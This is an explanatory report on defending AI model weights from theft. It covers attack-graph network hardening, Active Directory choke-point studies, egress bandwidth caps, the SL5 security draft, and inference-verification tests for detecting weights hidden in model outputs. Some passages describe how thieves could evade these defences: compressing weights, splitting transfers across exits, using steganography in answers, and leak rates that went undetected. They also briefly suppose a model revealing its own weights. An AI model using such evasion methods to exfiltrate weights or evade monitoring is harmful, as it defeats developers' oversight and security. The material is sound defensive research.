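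Wang, Noel and Jajodia developed the method in *Minimum-Cost Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs* (2006). Their program works backwards from the target. It replaces each condition with the exploits that could produce it, and each exploit with the conditions it needs, until only initial conditions remain. This gives a formula for when the attack succeeds, and the formula's negation describes every way to prevent the attack.

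Take the imaginary company again, and add an old backup of the weights on a poorly protected file server. Four conditions matter:

| Condition | Cost to remove |
|---|---|
| *a*: a stolen password is enough to log in to the weight store | 11 |
| *b*: the store can send large files over the network | 10 |
| *c*: the store accepts physical media | 3 |
| *d*: the old backup is within an attacker's reach | 4 |

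A thief who logs in to the store still needs a way out, but the backup needs neither. The theft succeeds if

(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or *d*.

It fails if every one of these alternatives fails:

(not *a* or not *b*) and (not *a* or not *c*) and not *d*.

Multiplying this out, as in ordinary algebra, and dropping any fix that contains a smaller one leaves

(not *a* and not *d*) or (not *b* and not *c* and not *d*).

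The minimal fixes are therefore {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*, *d*}. Removing *a* and *d* costs 15, and removing *b*, *c* and *d* costs 17, so the company should buy the hardware keys and secure the backup. Both fixes include *d*, so the choice depends only on whether the keys cost more than closing the two exits. If the keys cost 14 instead of 11, closing the exits would be cheaper, even though that fix removes more conditions.

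The slow step is multiplying out. If there are 20 separate thefts and each needs two conditions of its own, the defender can stop each theft in two ways, which gives more than a million minimal fixes. With 40 thefts there are more than a trillion. Here the defender can easily find the cheapest fix without listing them all, by removing the cheaper condition of each pair, but that shortcut fails when thefts share conditions. Islam's *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs* compares quicker rules of thumb with the exact method, and also considers how to harden a network partially when the budget cannot cover a complete fix.

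### A faster search and its price

Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012) addressed both the slow search and the shared controls in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*. They objected that earlier work assigned a cost to each condition separately, although patching many systems may cost nearly the same as patching one. Their method instead assigns costs to actions, and one action can remove several conditions.

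Their patent on the method, *Methods and systems for determining hardening strategies* (2015), returns to the network with the database. One fix removes two conditions, both involving the file-transfer service on the database machine, and another removes three. The shorter list looks cheaper, but it requires shutting the service down for everyone, at a cost of 20. A single action, blocking all traffic from the attacker's machine, removes the other three conditions for 10. (It also assumes that the defender knows which machine the attacker will use, which is rarely true outside an example.)

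The patent requires that an action cost at least as much as any action that removes only some of the same conditions. The example breaks this rule, because stopping the remote-login service costs 15, while blocking the attacker's machine removes the same condition and two others for 10. The costs are still plausible, because stopping a service inconveniences legitimate users, who don't appear in the attack graph.

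The search runs forwards, from the initial conditions to the target, and builds up a list of possible fixes at each node:

- For an initial condition, it lists the actions that remove it.
- For an exploit, it pools the lists of all the conditions the exploit needs, since removing any one of them is enough.
- For a condition that exploits can produce, it combines one fix from each exploit's list, since the defender has to stop them all.

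After processing each node, the program keeps only the *k* cheapest fixes. This can raise the final cost but never leaves an attack open, because every fix it keeps is complete for its node.

A second example in the patent shows how a small *k* can raise the cost. Two exploits lead to the target. Action A1 stops one and A3 stops the other, at a cost of 10 each, while A2 stops both at a cost of 18. With *k* = 1, the program keeps A1 for one exploit and A3 for the other, for a total cost of 20. It discards A2 because A2 costs more than A1 or A3 when each exploit is considered separately. With *k* = 2, it also keeps A2 for both exploits and finds the best solution, which costs 18.

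For *k* = 1, the program's fix can cost up to *n*^(*d*/2) times as much as the cheapest one, where *n* is the largest number of links into any node and *d* is the depth of the graph. Mistakes can multiply from layer to layer, so with three links into each node and a depth of six, the fix could cost 27 times the minimum. Albanese and colleagues report that running time in their experiments grew in proportion to the size of the graph, and according to the patent, the cost ratio is far smaller in practice.

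A larger *k* improves the answer but takes longer. If five exploits can produce a condition and the program keeps ten fixes for each, it has to consider up to 100,000 combinations at that node. The method also needs the graph to be a tree. Converting a graph with many shared conditions into a tree means copying those conditions, so a running time proportional to the tree's size may still be long.

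### Getting back to an ordinary minimum cut

Ordinary minimum cuts are much easier to compute, so an analyst may prefer to simplify the problem into one. With shared controls, the simplest approach is to give every link a control blocks the full cost of that control, unless a separate fix for the link is cheaper. Any cut the program finds this way is valid, and its actual cost is no higher than the program's figure. But the method ignores the savings from using one control to block several links, which is why the program selects the exits at a cost of 13 when the keys would be enough at 11.

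The opposite approach divides a control's price among the links it blocks. The keys block three links, so each would cost 11/3, and the cheapest cut would be the two links into the weight store, at about 7.3. This figure is too low because nobody can buy two thirds of the keys. It is still a useful lower bound on the true minimum, because the shares assigned to a control's links never add up to more than its price. Together, the two calculations show that the cheapest protection costs between 7.3 and 13. If they had given the same number, the analyst would have known the exact answer without solving the hard problem.

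An ordinary graph can sometimes represent an AND without changing the minimum cut. The formula for the theft can be rewritten as (*a* and (*b* or *c*)) or *d*, in which each condition appears once. In the corresponding graph, a link for *a* leads to a fork with parallel links for *b* and *c*, while *d* has its own link from start to target. The minimum cut still costs 15. This method fails when the same condition has to appear in several places. Suppose a thief needs the approval of any two of three employees, and protecting each employee from bribery costs 5. Protecting two of them is enough, at a cost of 10. But if the analyst draws one path for each pair of employees, each employee appears on two paths, and an ordinary minimum-cut program treats each appearance as a separate link. It then has to cut three links, at a cost of 15.

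When rewriting doesn't work, the analyst can assume that the attacker already meets some of the conditions. If the company assumes that a thief can always obtain a login to the weight store, the theft succeeds if any of *b*, *c* or *d* holds, and the only minimal fix is to remove all three, at a cost of 17. That is 2 more than necessary if the hardware keys work as intended, but the company's protection no longer depends on them. The extra 2 may be worth paying against a state that can bribe an administrator.

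## What studies of networks show about choke points

Cutting a few shared steps first makes most sense if attack paths in real networks run through a few places. Most of the public evidence comes from office networks, and much of it concerns the software that manages logins. Researchers have found points where many paths meet, but how much the paths converge varies enormously, and the points on the most paths are not always the best ones to block.

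### How logins create attack paths

Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, runs in up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies, according to a survey that Ngo cites. It keeps a record of every user, computer and group, and administrators use it to give some of them control over others. The simplest attack graphs of Active Directory have three kinds of link:

- from an account to a group it belongs to, because members share the group's rights
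- from an account or group to a computer it administers
- from a computer to the account of anyone logged in to it

The last kind exists because a computer stores the credentials of people who log in, here as digital tickets that let the computer act on their behalf. An attacker who steals the ticket of someone who administers other computers can take over those computers, steal the tickets stored there and repeat the process. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack.

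Microsoft recommends sorting accounts and computers into tiers, which should stop attackers from moving up from ordinary accounts to Tier 0, the tier that controls the whole directory. Ordinary staff and their machines go in Tier 2 or below. An account may control only things in its own tier or lower ones, and a Tier 0 administrator must never log in to a lower-tier machine, because a single such login creates a link from that machine up to Tier 0. Such links are common. Ngo cites a 2025 industry report in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0.

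### One organisation's logins

Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft studied one large, unnamed organisation. They combined eight and a half days of login records from March 2007 with lists of group members and administrator rights. The resulting graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, joined by about 4.5 million links.

They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to, and calculated how far an attacker could get from each. From 981 of them, the attacker could take over more than 1,000 other machines. This calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. The researchers also tried the assumption most favorable to the defender, that tickets disappear immediately after login and no login recurs. Even then, an attacker starting from a typical machine could take over more than 700 others within a day.

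The Heat-ray program approximates a *sparsest cut*, a small set of links whose removal splits the network into large separate pieces. It does not compute a minimum cut because it has no single target to protect. To find the links quickly, it samples shortest paths between machines and counts how many cross each link. An administrator accepts or rejects the changes the program proposes, and the program uses these answers to estimate which other changes would be acceptable.

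Each round produced 900 proposals. The researchers judged them by rules they wrote after working with the organisation's administrators, and accepted 78 in the first round. Nine removed administrator rights from oversized groups, and 69 changed automated tasks that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. These changes reduced the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, 41 remained, 96% fewer than at the start. The exercise took less than three hours, most of which the researchers spent reading proposals.

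Paths converged in this organisation because a few accounts and groups had far more access than the rest. About 30,000 accounts logged in to only one machine, while a small number logged in to very many. But simple rules for finding the powerful accounts and groups worked much less well than Heat-ray:

| Method | Dangerous starting points left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Limit powerful accounts to one machine each | about 776 |
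| Remove administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines | about 503 |
| Both of these rules | about 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

An even simpler rule, removing administrator rights from the largest groups, achieved almost nothing, because only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had such rights on any machine. The size of an account or group is a poor guide to its importance, which also depends on what leads to it and what it leads to.

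The 96% figure comes from deleting links in a graph, not from attacking the real network after the changes. If 4.1% of machines are still dangerous starting points, an attacker who takes over 20 machines at random has a 57% chance of getting at least one of them. The measure also counts only attacks that reach more than 1,000 machines, so an attacker who can reach 900 counts as contained, even if one of them holds the organisation's most valuable file.

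### The 2% figure

A much larger sample comes from XM Cyber, which sells software for finding attack paths. *The State of Exposure Management in 2023* (2023) covers tens of thousands of assessments that the company's software ran for customers during 2022. The software found more than 60 million exposures, each a vulnerable resource paired with a technique an attacker could use against it. XM Cyber gave anonymised data to Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse.

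The typical organisation had 11,000 exposures, though a quarter had fewer than 1,800 and a quarter had more than 59,100. About 75% of exposures were dead ends, from which an attacker could not reach anything the organisation had classed as critical. About 2%, or roughly 200 in a typical organisation, lay on choke points, a term the vendors use loosely for places where several attack paths converge. Cyentia Institute's *Visualizing the Value of Attack Path Choke Points for Prioritization* reports that about one choke point in four exposed at least 10% of an organisation's critical assets.

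XM Cyber concludes that fixing this 2% would "practically eliminate all attack paths to critical assets". The percentage alone cannot support that conclusion, because choke points need not form a cut set.

However, the same report found that an attacker could reach 52% of critical assets in customers' own networks in one step from the first foothold, and 92% in cloud systems, which run on computers rented from providers such as Amazon. A one-step path has no midpoint where it could merge with other paths, so the defender has to block it at the starting machine or at the asset itself.

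The share of exposures on choke points also depends on which assets an organisation calls critical. If an AI company counts only its main weight store as critical, most weaknesses in its staff network may be dead ends, and the remaining paths may converge on a few systems near the store. If it also counts every server that holds a working copy of the weights, some dead ends become routes to a critical asset, and more systems become choke points.

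XM Cyber's *The State of Exposure Management in 2024* (2024), based on assessments from 2023, reports that the typical organisation now had 15,000 exposures. About 1.5% of exposures overall were on choke points, but the share ranged from 0.2% to 33% across industries and was highest among energy and utility companies. A typical company in that sector had about 11,000 exposures, so a third of them would mean more than 3,600 fixes instead of 200. XM Cyber suggests that these companies have many critical assets on "relatively flat" networks (those with few internal barriers).

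The 2024 report also compares organisations by XM Cyber's own security score. The share on choke points was 7.7% among the lowest scorers and 0.33% among the highest, a 23-fold difference. The score itself depends on the number and complexity of paths to critical assets, which weakens the evidence that better security reduces choke points.

XM Cyber has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a product that finds choke points, and its customers may not be typical. Cyentia's analysis reduces the risk of arithmetic errors, but it cannot correct for which organisations bought the software or which assets they marked as critical. The figures support the modest claim that most weaknesses in a large network do not lead to its most valuable systems, but an AI developer cannot use them to work out how many fixes it would need.

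### BloodHound and the problem of a small budget

Cyentia Institute's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023) attributes 82% of exposures to techniques aimed at Active Directory. The best-known tool for mapping these exposures is BloodHound, which was inspired by Heat-ray. From an attacker's possible starting account, BloodHound finds the path with the fewest steps to Domain Admin, the most powerful kind of account. Attackers who once had to explore a network by trial and error can now follow that path, and defenders use the same map to find links to remove.

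Removing a link takes work, because someone has to check that no one needs the permission. Researchers at the University of Adelaide have therefore studied which links to block when a defender can block only a few. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) models the problem as a game. The defender blocks up to a set number of links. The attacker then starts from a randomly chosen account, sees what the defender has blocked, and takes the shortest remaining path to Domain Admin. Each step fails 5% of the time, so an attack along an unblocked six-step path succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

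They tested their methods on an artificial network with 5,997 nodes and 18,795 links. Only 339 of the nodes could reach Domain Admin, so the defence could ignore the rest. Blocking the best possible set of ten links reduced the attacker's average success rate to 31%, and the program found that set in under six seconds. A greedy method, which repeatedly blocks whichever single link helps most at that point, took a tenth of a second but left the success rate at 48%.

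The greedy method fails when the attacker has substitute links. Suppose three staff accounts all lead to one server, and two links lead from the server to Domain Admin. A defender who can block two links can stop all three accounts by blocking the two that leave the server. Blocking only one of these achieves nothing, because the attacker can use the other, so the greedy method blocks two of the three staff accounts instead and leaves the third open. The two exits from the imaginary AI company's weight store are also substitutes.

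A follow-up paper, *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022), gave the attacker a choice of 20 starting points. Steps that relied on finding someone logged in failed 20% of the time, and other steps 5%. The table shows the attacker's average success rate over ten trials on each of three artificial networks.

| Nodes | Links | 5 blocked, greedy | 5 blocked, best | 10 blocked, greedy | 10 blocked, best |
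|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 52.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 12,001 | 45,780 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| 3,015 | 12,775 | 44.8% | 40.9% | 44.8% | 31.5% |

Doubling the budget barely helped the greedy method. It made no difference on two of the three networks, probably because the attacker had several equally good routes left and blocking any one of them had no effect. With the best choice of links, doubling the budget reduced the attacker's success rate from 48.0% to 26.3% on one network and from 37.3% to 11.7% on another. A company that blocks links one at a time and sees little improvement could wrongly conclude that blocking does not work, when a different set of links would have helped much more.

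Guo and colleagues found the best links to block in a tenth of a second or less, even though the problem is NP-hard in general. They assumed that an attacker has only one useful next step from most accounts and machines, so their program could merge each chain of such steps into a single link and solve a much smaller problem. Another of their exact methods, without this merging, took more than four hours to choose five links to block on the network with 12,001 nodes, and could not handle ten.

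They also let the defender block links at random, against an attacker who knows the probabilities but not which links are blocked at that moment. On the network with 12,001 nodes and a budget of ten, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 11.7% to 2.3%. That result assumes a single attempt. If an attacker could try 30 times, with the blocked links chosen afresh each time, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. Random blocking is therefore better suited to stopping a thief who gets only one attempt than a state that can keep trying for years.

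All of these networks came from software that generates imitation directories, because organisations keep their real attack graphs secret. The main results also don't include a success rate for a network with nothing blocked. These results are more useful for choosing a method than for estimating how much protection ten blocked links would give a real company.

### When counting paths and cutting paths disagree

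Ngo tested a different defence, honeypots, decoys that detect an attacker who touches them. In the model, an attacker cannot pass through a computer with a honeypot without being detected. The defender had ten honeypots and the attacker had 50 possible starting points. One kind of attacker could not see the honeypots and picked a shortest path at random, while the other could see them and took paths that avoided them.

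Counting paths worked very well against the attacker who could not see the honeypots. A simple method repeatedly placed a honeypot on the computer that lay on the largest number of shortest paths. It matched the best possible placement on four of six artificial networks and came close on the other two. This is expected, because an attacker who chooses a path at random is most likely to pass through a computer that lies on many paths.

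Honeypots at those busy points gave little protection against the attacker who could see them. On a network of 3,123 nodes, the best placement against the attacker who could not see the honeypots reduced that attacker's success rate to 14%, but the attacker who could see them could still reach Domain Admin from 99% of the starting points. A placement designed for the attacker who could see them reduced that 99% to 61%. Anyone who ranks controls by how many paths they block is, in effect, planning for a thief who does not look for another route. That may be reasonable for automated attacks, but not for a foreign intelligence service.

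Minimum cuts can also lead to poor choices when there are too few honeypots for a complete cut. Ngo tried a method that computed a separate minimum cut for each starting point, then made the cuts that needed the fewest honeypots until none were left. On the 3,123-node network, this left 77% of starting points connected to Domain Admin, compared with 61% for the best placement. On another network the figures were 54% and 35%. Because the method computes each cut separately, it can leave out a computer that would help to disconnect many starting points at once.

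Ngo's largest network had about 137,000 nodes and was modelled on the directory of a real university. The program took about 15 seconds to find the best placement against the unseeing attacker, which reduced that attacker's success rate to 60%. But ten honeypots could not disconnect any starting point from Domain Admin. In a version one tenth the size, 98% of starting points stayed connected. The networks built to resemble a real organisation showed the least convergence, which suggests that results from generic artificial networks may be too optimistic. However, two networks modelled on one university are limited evidence, and the model allowed honeypots only on computers, not on accounts or groups.

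### From office networks to weight storage

None of these studies covers a frontier AI developer, and developers have good reason to keep their attack graphs private. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because such data is "a map for how to compromise these machines". How well the results apply to AI developers depends on how weight storage differs from an office network.

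Heat-ray protects many ordinary machines from a spreading attack, whereas a developer protecting weights has only one or a few targets. A change that breaks up the staff network might not affect the path from an administrator's account to the weight store. A minimum cut therefore suits this problem better than a sparsest cut, and the 96% fall in dangerous starting points can't be used to predict what a minimum cut would achieve.

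The directory studies also leave out much of what a weight thief might do. Their links are mostly logins, memberships and administrator rights, and their attacks end when the thief gains control of accounts or machines. They do not include bribed employees who already have access, tampered hardware, or moving a very large file out of the building. Bribery and tampered hardware would give an attacker more ways around a cut in the directory. The file's size helps the defender, because every digital theft has to end with a slow transfer.

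Where the weights are kept matters too. XM Cyber's 2024 report found that attackers could move from internal networks into cloud systems in 70% of organisations, and that 88% of critical assets in the cloud were then one step away. A developer that runs its models at several cloud providers could have many copies of the weights, each reachable by its own short path. Its share of exposures on choke points might then be closer to an energy company's one-third than to the typical firm's 2%.

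A developer has one advantage over the organisation in Heat-ray. In 2007 that organisation had more than 90,000 accounts, and 41 dangerous starting points remained partly because its powerful administrators had to log in somewhere. Far fewer people need direct access to model weights, so a developer can restrict that access to a few dedicated machines. It can design the storage so that attack paths converge, instead of relying on chance.

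## Limits on outgoing data as the cut closest to the weights

A developer can most easily make attack paths converge where data leaves, because every remote theft has to end with the slow transfer of a very large file. A control on outgoing data therefore works against all remote routes at once, including routes into the weight store that nobody has identified.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Unlike the blocked links in the imaginary company, a capped link stays open, so an attacker can still copy the weights out slowly. The cap works as a cut only if the transfer would take longer than the attacker can go unnoticed, or longer than the model remains worth stealing.

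### How long the transfer takes

The time needed to send a file out is its size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte takes 11.6 days at one megabyte per second and about 3.2 years at ten kilobytes per second.

Compression shortens these times. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could round each one to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. Extra exits also shorten the times if each has its own cap. A larger model takes longer to steal, in proportion to its file size.

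| What has to leave | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 4 terabytes | 46 days | 12.7 years |
| 1 terabyte, compressed to a quarter | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 1 terabyte, through ten exits with this cap on each | 28 hours | 3.8 months |
| 1 terabyte, compressed, through ten exits | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cap that seemed to delay theft by three years may therefore delay it by only a month. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an intruder controls 10,000 servers and each one leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights. Such a theft could finish before anyone could react. Because an intruder can use one exit in place of another, the cap has to apply to the total data leaving through all of them.

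A defender can also work backwards from how long the weights must stay safe. If a thief can compress a one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size, preventing its theft for two years requires limiting outgoing data across all exits to a total of about 4 kilobytes per second. For a ten-terabyte model, the limit is about 40 kilobytes per second.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In 2024, contributors to an online AI safety forum proposed upload limits to protect model weights. They thought that everything a company's best model writes for customers might total about as much data as the weights, so a cap could be fairly tight without disrupting service to customers.

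Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections called ASL-3. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where the weights are kept. If a theft causes unusual bandwidth use, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the egress limits as preliminary and experimental, whereas many of the other new controls followed practices that security-conscious companies already used.

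Anthropic did not claim that the first version's limits were tight enough to stop a theft by themselves. It expected to lower them over time until a thief who had already broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. As a side benefit, engineers effectively mapped the part of the attack graph around the exits, because they had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could restrict it.

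In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the bandwidth limits first in its list of ten notable controls on weight security. It claimed only that the limits make weights of several terabytes slower to steal and an attempt easier to detect. The limits were still on the August list. Neither the 2025 description nor the February one gives a rate, so an outsider cannot work out how many days the limits would delay a theft.

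Anthropic later set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). This is stricter than an ordinary cap, which slows traffic through every exit but leaves them all open. Under a default block, data can leave only through exits that have been granted an exception, so the combined rate of those exits determines how long a theft would take. Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

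### The physical cap in the SL5 draft

Anthropic's approach relies on noticing the thief in time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft first published in March, sets out a cap on outgoing data that should hold even if nobody notices the theft. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029.

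The draft standard places the weights, and every system that needs direct access to them, in weight enclaves, which are isolated zones inside a larger company network that has no connection to the outside world. It adapts a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The original text of SC-7(10), the control that governs outgoing data, requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving without authorisation and to test this at intervals of its own choosing.

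Thiergart and colleagues add that the organisation must limit the bandwidth leaving each enclave with hardware that physically cannot send data faster than a fixed rate. A thief who takes over an administrator's account may be able to raise a limit set in software, but would need physical access to the device to get past a hardware limit.

The draft leaves each organisation to set its own cap, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. The control's main stated assumption is that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where this is false, the organisation needs a different control.

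Several measures help keep the assumption true. Systems that handle a lot of data can move inside the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. Other systems can shrink their outputs before sending them, for example by combining results or removing the "thinking" text a model writes before its answer. A highly capable model could also send out only the plan of an experiment, for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

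Besides the cap, the draft also calls for bandwidth accounting, analysis of traffic patterns and checks for hidden messages. The cap limits the damage if all of these fail. Even then, a remote thief would have moved the data only into the wider company network and would need another way out of it. This design suits a model that a developer uses internally, and the draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. A model that answers the public can't run in a network with no outside connections.

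### What the cap costs training and research

Transfers above the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, which makes it hard to train one model at several sites. During training, each site calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the weights, and the sites need to combine their gradients. A gradient normally has one entry per weight. With a trillion weights and two bytes per entry, it would be two terabytes and take 23 days to send under a cap of one megabyte per second. A defender could not tell it from a stolen copy of the model by size alone.

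Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They suggest one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. A courier carrying two terabytes a day would average 23 megabytes per second, much faster than the capped line, but the training method would have to tolerate a day's delay between updates. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance network link could be secure enough to relax the rule.

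The enclave is also likely to slow down researchers' quick, improvised experiments. Fine-tuning a model or studying its internal workings requires direct access to the weights, so that work has to happen inside the enclave, where only tested and signed software may run.

In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is also when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to see how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not concentrated on physical security to match. It now plans to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic's update on this work does not include the size of the productivity loss.

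Blocking outbound traffic by default was part of a broader effort that began in April. Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams paused most new features. Both changes were for the whole effort, so the share due to controls on outgoing data is unknown.

### Why the cap cannot be zero

A company that sells access to a model has to send out answers. At about four bytes per token, ten kilobytes per second carries 2,500 tokens per second, enough for 50 simultaneous conversations if each customer receives 50 tokens per second. One megabyte per second is enough for 5,000 conversations.

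Rinberg and colleagues estimate that large providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, and their main example uses 1,000 gigabytes. A channel that carries 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day could carry a one-terabyte model in the same time. A cap set just above normal traffic would therefore do little to prevent theft from a popular service if the thief could use the whole channel.

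A thief who used the whole channel openly would risk being caught, because even simple filters can spot answers made of long strings of numbers. A more careful thief who controls the server could hide data in answers that look ordinary, which is called steganography. Inference verification defends against this by checking that each answer came from correctly running the trained model, a process called inference.

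The check works because an answer can be reproduced. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose one. All the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that fixes the whole sequence. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and see which tokens an honest server should have sent. A server that hides data in an answer has to send different tokens at some positions.

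A separate, trusted server repeats the computation. Because it already has the complete answer, it can process all the positions together, typically three to ten times as fast as generating text from scratch.

Even an honest server won't always produce the same tokens as the trusted server, because rounding differences between runs can change the outcome when two tokens are almost tied. The trusted server therefore scores each token by how likely an honest server would be to produce it. To avoid detection, a thief can only make changes that rounding errors could explain, which limits how much data the thief can hide in each answer.

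Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights, it cut the information a thief could get out to less than 0.5% of what was possible before. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about how often the method wrongly flags honest output. The abstract gives a rate below 1%, while the list of results gives 0.01%.

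A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size also cuts the 200 days to about 50. However, the effects of verification and a cap multiply. If the service can run under a cap of one megabyte per second, and verification limits a thief to 0.5% of that, stealing one terabyte takes 6.3 years, or about 19 months if the weights are compressed to a quarter of that size.

Verification protects only against a server that departs from the correct calculation. If the model itself revealed its weights as part of its intended behaviour, repeating the calculation would give the same output, and the output would pass the check.

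By October 2026, Anthropic, which employs one of the paper's researchers, had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. To support the prototype, the company began adding digital signatures to all its internal token traffic. The signatures have exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient thief may alter each answer so little that no single answer looks suspicious. The defender then has to combine evidence from many answers, which makes false alarms more likely. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unaltered answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 answers is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%.

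*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The test first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. A mismatch counts as large when the expected token scored far above the alternatives, because rounding rarely changes the choice in such cases. The test then keeps a running score, starting at 1, that rises with each new answer containing a mismatch of the kind being tracked and falls with each one that doesn't.

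Suppose 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The test might multiply the score by 1.9 for each answer with a mismatch and by 0.9 for each answer without one. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If tampering raises the share of answers with a mismatch to half, a typical pair of answers, one with a mismatch and one without, multiplies the score by 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.71, and the score passes 200 after about 20 answers.

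The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they measured the honest rates badly, which brings the total to 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software that runs it resemble those used for the measurements, so a company that changes its software may have to measure again.

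The test was run on four models against two kinds of simulated thief. The first did not know the seed, so it could not tell which token the trusted server would expect. The second knew the seed and made its changes look like rounding errors. The last column gives results for the second thief at the highest leakage rate compared, which was between 0.03 and 0.05 bits per token.

| Model | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Median answers until alarm, seed unknown to thief | Caught within 250 answers, seed known to thief |
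|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

The test caught a thief who lacked the seed in every run on every model, and it never raised a false alarm on honest traffic. The researchers resampled a limited pool of answers to produce the 1,000 runs per model, so this perfect record is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate runs would be. Against a thief who had the seed, the result depended on how noisy the model was. On two models, honest answers contained enough large mismatches to hide the tampering. Keeping the seeds from anyone attacking the servers is therefore as valuable as improving the test.

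One of the two is Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold slowdown. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier paper's rule for classifying tokens, raising the alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. This produced false alarms on at least 98% of honest runs for every model and never caught the thief without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine warnings over time, so another way of using their rule might do better. But given these results, a company can't install the 2025 method and count on a 200-fold slowdown.

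The undetected leaks were slow. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest one in the comparison carried 0.03 bits per token, or about a thousandth of the data in the text. With 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, stealing one terabyte at that rate would take nearly three years, or about nine months if the terabyte were first compressed to a quarter of its size. A faster leak might also have gone undetected, since the researchers found no rate at which the test began to detect this thief on this model.

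### What can still get out

The cap covers only data that leaves by network. The SL5 draft sends large transfers out on physical media, so people get used to seeing media leave the building, and guarding them matters as much as the cap. The imaginary company had the same two exits, and closing only one left half of its attack paths open. If someone steals a drive, encryption helps only while the thief doesn't have the key.

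The cap protects only the places that have it, so copies of the weights kept elsewhere are another gap. Anthropic lists a separate control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. A company with several enclaves also has several capped exits, and a thief who could use them all would copy the weights out sooner.

The cap also doesn't prevent distillation, because training an imitation takes only the model's answers. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts an imitation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves the copy in areas such as coding, cyber-offence or biology. If each transcript holds 10,000 tokens, 10,000 transcripts total 400 megabytes, which can be sent in 11 hours under a cap of ten kilobytes per second.

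Anthropic defends against imitation by changing what the answers contain. Its systems summarise the model's thinking, and a smaller model rewrites some of the text between the steps of a long task. In tests, this clearly reduced how much a copying model gained in coding and cyber tasks, but results in biology were mixed. The company considers the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Removing the thinking text, which the SL5 draft suggests for saving bandwidth, would probably also help against imitation.

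Small secrets are the hardest to contain with limits on outgoing data, because any cap that lets through a single useful answer also lets through enough data to carry a cryptographic key. A 32-byte key crosses a boundary capped at ten kilobytes per second in about three milliseconds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the slow leaks their test misses could still carry secrets of this size.

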